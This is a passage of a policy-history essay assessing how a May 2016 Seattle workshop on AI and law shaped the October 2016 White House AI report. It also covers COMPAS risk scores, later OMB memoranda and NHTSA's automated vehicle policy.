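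The COMPAS record supports her first proposal well. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men with a high rating reoffended within two years but only 48 percent of women, so the same label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. New York began using COMPAS in 2001 but published no full statistical evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not examine race. An official with modest statistical training could have asked about both before signing a contract, and Calo's point about procurement would have helped there.

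Teaching designers ethics is a slower and less certain remedy. It might have led a designer to notice that questions about a parent's imprisonment penalise people for something they did not do, but it would not have settled which error rate to equalise. It also gives a defendant nothing to rely on in court.

According to Conn, Domingos said that learning systems are fallible and often fail in ways that people do not. This makes human review harder than it sounds, because a clerk who has spent years catching human errors may miss a mistake unlike any a colleague would make. Domingos also said that worries about privacy were really about control, and put the question as "Who controls data about me?" The accounts by MIT Technology Review, Conn and Voices of VR include no remarks by Mulligan.

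### Federal rules for agencies

The main federal rules on agencies' own use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and keep it under human oversight. They must also offer the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". OMB gave agencies a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any system that fell short unless they had a waiver. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI, and another in December 2025 added contract terms on the accuracy and political neutrality of large language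 models. The 2025 rules are weaker on notice than the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum, which required agencies to inform people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The 2025 rules bind only federal agencies, so they do not help a defendant scored by a county jail, and they exempt national security systems, so they may not cover Calo's example of the no-fly list.

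## How much did the workshop shape the 2016 White House reports?

The workshop's influence on the White House reports was probably modest, and it is hard to isolate. In the October report, the NSTC subcommittee named the Seattle workshop as a source for one theme, fairness and accountability, and gave two other workshops equal credit. Several of the report's 23 recommendations resemble proposals that speakers made in Seattle, but the subcommittee did not acknowledge those proposals in any of them. Liability and information fiduciaries do not appear at all.

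### From the workshop to the report

Felten and Lyons spoke in Seattle and helped run the subcommittee, so they could bring ideas from the workshop directly into the report. According to MIT Technology Review, Felten told the audience that AI issues were "popping up all over the government" and that the White House would soon ask the public for comments.

OSTP issued this request for information in June, closed it on 22 July and published the 161 responses on 6 September. The responses came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry, according to Felten and Lyons (2016), who announced the release. The subcommittee also had material from the four later workshops and from three earlier White House reports on big data, the analysis of very large collections of information.

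The request covered the same topics as the workshops, so the subcommittee could receive the same idea from several sources. Under Recommendation 19, for example, professional societies should work toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The need for safety engineering was a common theme at the Pittsburgh workshop, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, also raised it in a written response. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with long-term risks from AI, includes an extract from that response. The recommendation alone doesn't show which source mattered more.

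Officials stayed in touch with at least one of the Seattle organisers. Stanford CIS's *UW law professor Ryan Calo to join experts at White House conference* announced that Calo would speak about regulation and AI safety on 13 October, on a panel chaired by the president's chief of staff. The October report came out on 12 October, so his talk could not have affected it.

### What the report credits to each workshop

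The October report lists all five workshops as part of its public outreach. Elsewhere it connects some of them with particular people or subjects:

| Workshop | What the report connects with it |
|---|---|
| Seattle | Justice, fairness and accountability (shared theme) |
| Washington, DC | The same shared theme; projects on wildlife, traffic and combat wounds |
| Palo Alto | Nothing beyond the list |
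| Pittsburgh | Safety engineering; Andrew Moore's case for extensive testing; a talk by the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| New York | The same shared theme; a speech by the economist Jason Furman |

The subcommittee did not identify anyone as a speaker in Seattle. It cited a book by Domingos and a Stanford study that Etzioni and Calo wrote with many others. The workshop on law therefore left fewer identifiable traces than the ones in Washington, Pittsburgh and New York.

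The strongest link between the workshop and the report concerns risk-scoring tools. The report calls them a "commonly cited example at the workshops" and refers to ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, and press coverage confirms that a Seattle panel discussed such a tool. But the investigation was national news, so officials would have known of it without the workshop. Conn reports that at the June workshop in Washington, two White House representatives, Roy Austin and Lynn Overmann, described their own difficulties with biased AI programs.

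The White House had also taken up fairness before any of the workshops, so the Seattle event may have reinforced the theme but did not introduce it. The White House published a report on big data in May 2014 and one on algorithms and civil rights in early May 2016, about three weeks before the Seattle event. The subcommittee acknowledged that both reports had raised the same concerns.

### The comparison with administrative agencies

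In its discussion of fairness, the October report includes an unusually developed legal idea, which it attributes only to "one speaker". The speaker compared AI's role in public decisions to that of administrative agencies. Congress often leaves detailed decisions to an agency because the agency's staff know the subject, as when the Environmental Protection Agency sets the limit for a pollutant. The agency must stay within the powers Congress gave it, follow fair procedures and submit to oversight, and a court can overturn an arbitrary decision. Some speakers wanted a similar theory for decisions that officials delegate to machines.

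Under such a theory, a court system that bought a risk-scoring tool might have to define what judges could use it for, publish evidence that it worked and let defendants contest their scores. AI experts at the same workshops warned that engineers often cannot explain a trained model's output, so the duty to give reasons would be harder to transfer.

The passage could refer to the workshop in Seattle, Washington, D.C., or New York, and press accounts of the Seattle workshop do not mention the comparison. Mulligan may have made it, given her later work with Kenneth Bamberger. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* summarises their argument that some software purchases are policy decisions. In their example, a state bought sentencing software and apparently let the vendor decide how to take account of gender. They argued that agencies making such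 choices should reason openly and avoid arbitrary results, as administrative law requires. This argument is close to the 2016 comparison but is poor evidence of who made it. The comparison can be attributed to the Seattle workshop only if it appears in the recording posted by the Tech Policy Lab.

### Recommendations that resemble the Seattle proposals

Crawford's proposal that students learn ethics alongside programming closely matches Recommendation 18, that schools and universities make ethics "an integral part of curricula" on AI and computer science. The subcommittee added that ethics teaching was not enough, because practitioners also need technical ways to act on good intentions. Many people in the field were making similar suggestions, so even a close match is weak evidence of influence.

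Crawford's other proposal was that public institutions using AI should employ people who understand its limits. Recommendation 5 is that agencies bring in senior technical experts when they set rules for products that contain AI. Recommendation 6 encourages exchanges of staff, which might bring a university computer scientist to a transport agency for a temporary post. Both concern agencies that regulate AI, while Crawford was talking about institutions that use it. Recommendation 4, that agencies share good practice and include AI in staff training, is at least as close to her proposal.

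Recommendations 16 and 17 cover the use of AI in important decisions about individuals. Under Recommendation 16, federal agencies should take extra care to ensure, through testing, that their systems are effective and fair. Under Recommendation 17, they should extend this to state and local governments that buy AI with federal grants by reviewing the terms of those grants. For example, the Justice Department could require a county that bought a risk-scoring tool with one of its grants to publish the tool's error rates by race. Calo had suggested in Seattle that the government use its purchasing power in place of regulation, and grant conditions work in much the same way.

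Neither recommendation would do much for the person being judged. The subcommittee did not propose a right to be told about an algorithm, to receive an explanation or to appeal. It discussed explanations but made no recommendation on Calo's question about how someone on the no-fly list could challenge a computer's judgment.

Felten and Etzioni both opposed broad regulation at the Seattle workshop, and so did the subcommittee in its October report. But the subcommittee based its position on the "general consensus" of the written comments, which favoured adapting existing rules, citing a summary by Felten and Lyons. People who answer a government request are not a representative sample, and Felten had stated the same view in Seattle a month before the request went out. The comments probably confirmed a position that officials already held, and the workshop gave Felten an occasion to announce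 it.

### The 20-year forecast

The October report also comes close to Etzioni's view that there was plenty of time to deal with artificial general intelligence. Its cover letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. According to the report, worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries are justified. In either case, the government should deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term ones.

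The subcommittee attributed its timeline to a consensus of private-sector experts and did not mention Etzioni. Its own evidence was more mixed, since half the AI researchers in a survey it cited thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone with that view could call human-level AI "very unlikely" by 2036 only if they thought nearly all of that probability fell in the last four years.

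Half of the 20 years have passed, and the forecast looks much too confident. Large language models have already reached two of the milestones that researchers at the workshops and related meetings suggested as possible signs that general AI was approaching. One was a single method that could handle tasks that had previously needed several. The other was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others, so that training in English-to-Spanish translation might help it translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry.

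The argument that the same policies would serve in either case works for research funding, which is useful under many forecasts. It works less well for legal powers, such as the power to stop a dangerous release. The government would need those powers before the danger arrived, and Congress may take years to create them. MIRI, which took the long-term risks seriously, still called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged those risks and supported research.

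### Smith's proposal and the federal vehicle policy

The closest parallel to Smith's public safety case is in a separate document, the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety, published it on 20 September 2016. The policy begins with guidance for manufacturers, followed by a model policy for the states and a review of the agency's existing powers.

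The guidance contains a 15-point safety assessment, which NHTSA's fact sheet *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety* describes as a way to set clear expectations for manufacturers. The points include the conditions in which a car can drive itself, how it detects other road users, what it does when a part fails and how the company tested it. In the invented case of the woman on the crossing, a manufacturer that followed the guidance would have addressed driving at dusk before putting the car on the road.

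Like Smith's proposal, the policy left the design to the company and asked for evidence of safety. It also covered updated and replacement equipment, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOT Releases Federal Automated Vehicle Policy*, so a company would have to reassess safety after a major change. But NHTSA chose the 15 subjects rather than having each company establish its own measures, as Smith wanted. NHTSA also suggested that manufacturers send their assessments to the agency in a letter, while Smith wanted them to argue the case in public.

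The policy also bears on who would decide when an AI was safe enough for the general public, a question that Smith raised in Seattle, according to Conn. In *Overview of the NHTSA's Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, Brown (2016) notes that the performance guidance was not binding, and that a car of conventional design faced no specific legal barrier to sale if it met existing safety standards. For such a car, the decision was mostly the manufacturer's, though NHTSA could order a recall if the car proved unreasonably dangerous.

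Any influence from Smith probably came through the earlier written versions of the proposal. In January 2016, four months before the workshop, the Department of Transportation promised guidance on automated vehicles.

The October report endorsed the department's approach and explained why evidence of safety was hard to obtain. Human drivers caused roughly one death for every 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need ten years to cover that distance, and one death more or less would be weak evidence of how safe the cars were. In Recommendation 7, the report therefore recommended that the department work with companies and researchers to share more safety data, including on near misses, which are much more common than deaths.

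### What the reports left out

The October report does not discuss who should pay when an AI system injures someone. It also does not mention information fiduciaries or mail-delivery robots.

Leaving out liability was partly excusable, because injury law belongs mainly to the states and the subcommittee was writing largely for federal agencies. A duty on information fiduciaries would probably have required legislation. Yet the subcommittee could have described these problems without solving them, as a committee of the European Parliament did in a draft report on civil law and robotics, published one week after the Seattle workshop. *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017) compares that draft with the October report. The European committee could not change the law by itself either, but it asked the European Commission to study new liability rules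 and suggested compulsory insurance and a register of robots.

Two companion reports show little sign of a connection with the Seattle workshop. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* came out alongside the October report, but a different NSTC subcommittee, the one for computing research, prepared it. Cath and colleagues quote its call for systems that can explain their results to users, such as doctors who must justify a diagnosis. The call resembles Crawford's concern about black boxes, but explainability was a common subject in computer science by 2016.

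*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* followed in December and fulfilled Recommendation 15. Its authors came from several White House offices, including OSTP and the National Economic Council, both hosts of the Seattle workshop. It recommended investing in AI, training people for future jobs and helping workers through the change. These subjects are much closer to those of the New York workshop, where Furman spoke about productivity and jobs. Cath and colleagues describe both documents without linking either to the Seattle workshop, though they were not looking for such a link.

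### Two criticisms and a partial defence

Crawford and Calo (2016) published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in Nature in the week the October report appeared. They had helped to organise the workshops, which they thought had shown that the whole field lacked an agreed way to assess AI's lasting effects on people, even though hospitals and courts were already using it.

One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending home patients with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital automatically put these patients in intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care, and the program learned from those records that they were safe. More data from the same hospital would have led to the same mistake, but someone who knew the admission rules could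 have found it. Crawford and Calo called this kind of inquiry social-systems analysis and wanted it done at every stage from a system's conception to its regulation, including the decision whether to build the system at all.

The October report partly anticipates them. It lists "rigorous evaluations of AI applications" among the things the government might fund, and a footnote calls for more research on AI's effects by people outside technical fields, but neither point became a recommendation. Recommendation 16 asks for tests of effectiveness and fairness, which an agency could run without studying how a system changed a hospital or a neighbourhood over several years.

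Cath and colleagues objected more broadly that the US government relied too much on companies to decide what good AI was, and that fitting AI into existing rules was like putting "new round pegs into old square holes". They wanted a larger role for government. They also said that the report favoured unbiased data without specifying who had the authority to certify it, and that ethics training could let governments pass responsibility to companies and citizens. But they praised the workshops and the request for information for encouraging public debate.

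The subcommittee described several specific methods of transparency, so the complaint that its report recommended none is only partly right. One method was to feed a system invented cases and see how its answers change. For example, an auditor could give a hiring program two applications that are identical except for the name. But none of the report's 23 recommendations required anyone to run such tests. The preference for existing rules is easier to defend where a capable regulator already exists, as with cars and aircraft, than for a tool like COMPAS, which no federal agency was responsible for approving.

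### After the Obama administration

Cath and colleagues doubted in early 2017 that the new Trump administration would carry out the recommendations. The subcommittee continued, however, and took on much of the practical work of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a more senior body that the administration set up within the NSTC in 2018. The Trump administration updated the research plan in 2019, and the Biden administration, which kept the subcommittee, updated it again in 2023. It is unclear what the subcommittee has done since January 2025.

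NHTSA replaced its vehicle policy in September 2017. The new version cut the assessment from 15 subjects to 12, dropping privacy, ethics and registration. The agency no longer asked companies to send it a letter and instead encouraged them to publish their assessments. This was closer to Smith's idea of a public case, but with even less supervision. In 2021 the agency ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, a firmer measure than the cooperation proposed in Recommendation 7.

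The preference for light regulation also outlasted Obama. In November 2020, OMB told agencies to avoid rules that needlessly held back AI. Its 2024 and 2025 memoranda on agencies' own use of AI did more to carry out the recommendations on expertise and fairness, by requiring testing and the appointment of chief AI officers.

Recommendation 17, on federal grants, seems to have made less progress. More than six years after the October report, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking OMB in *The White House Chapter* for new guidance on how agencies hand out federal funds. The draft SAFE AI Act of December 2026 goes well beyond all 23 recommendations, and its rule on developers' liability covers a subject that speakers raised in Seattle but the subcommittee left out.
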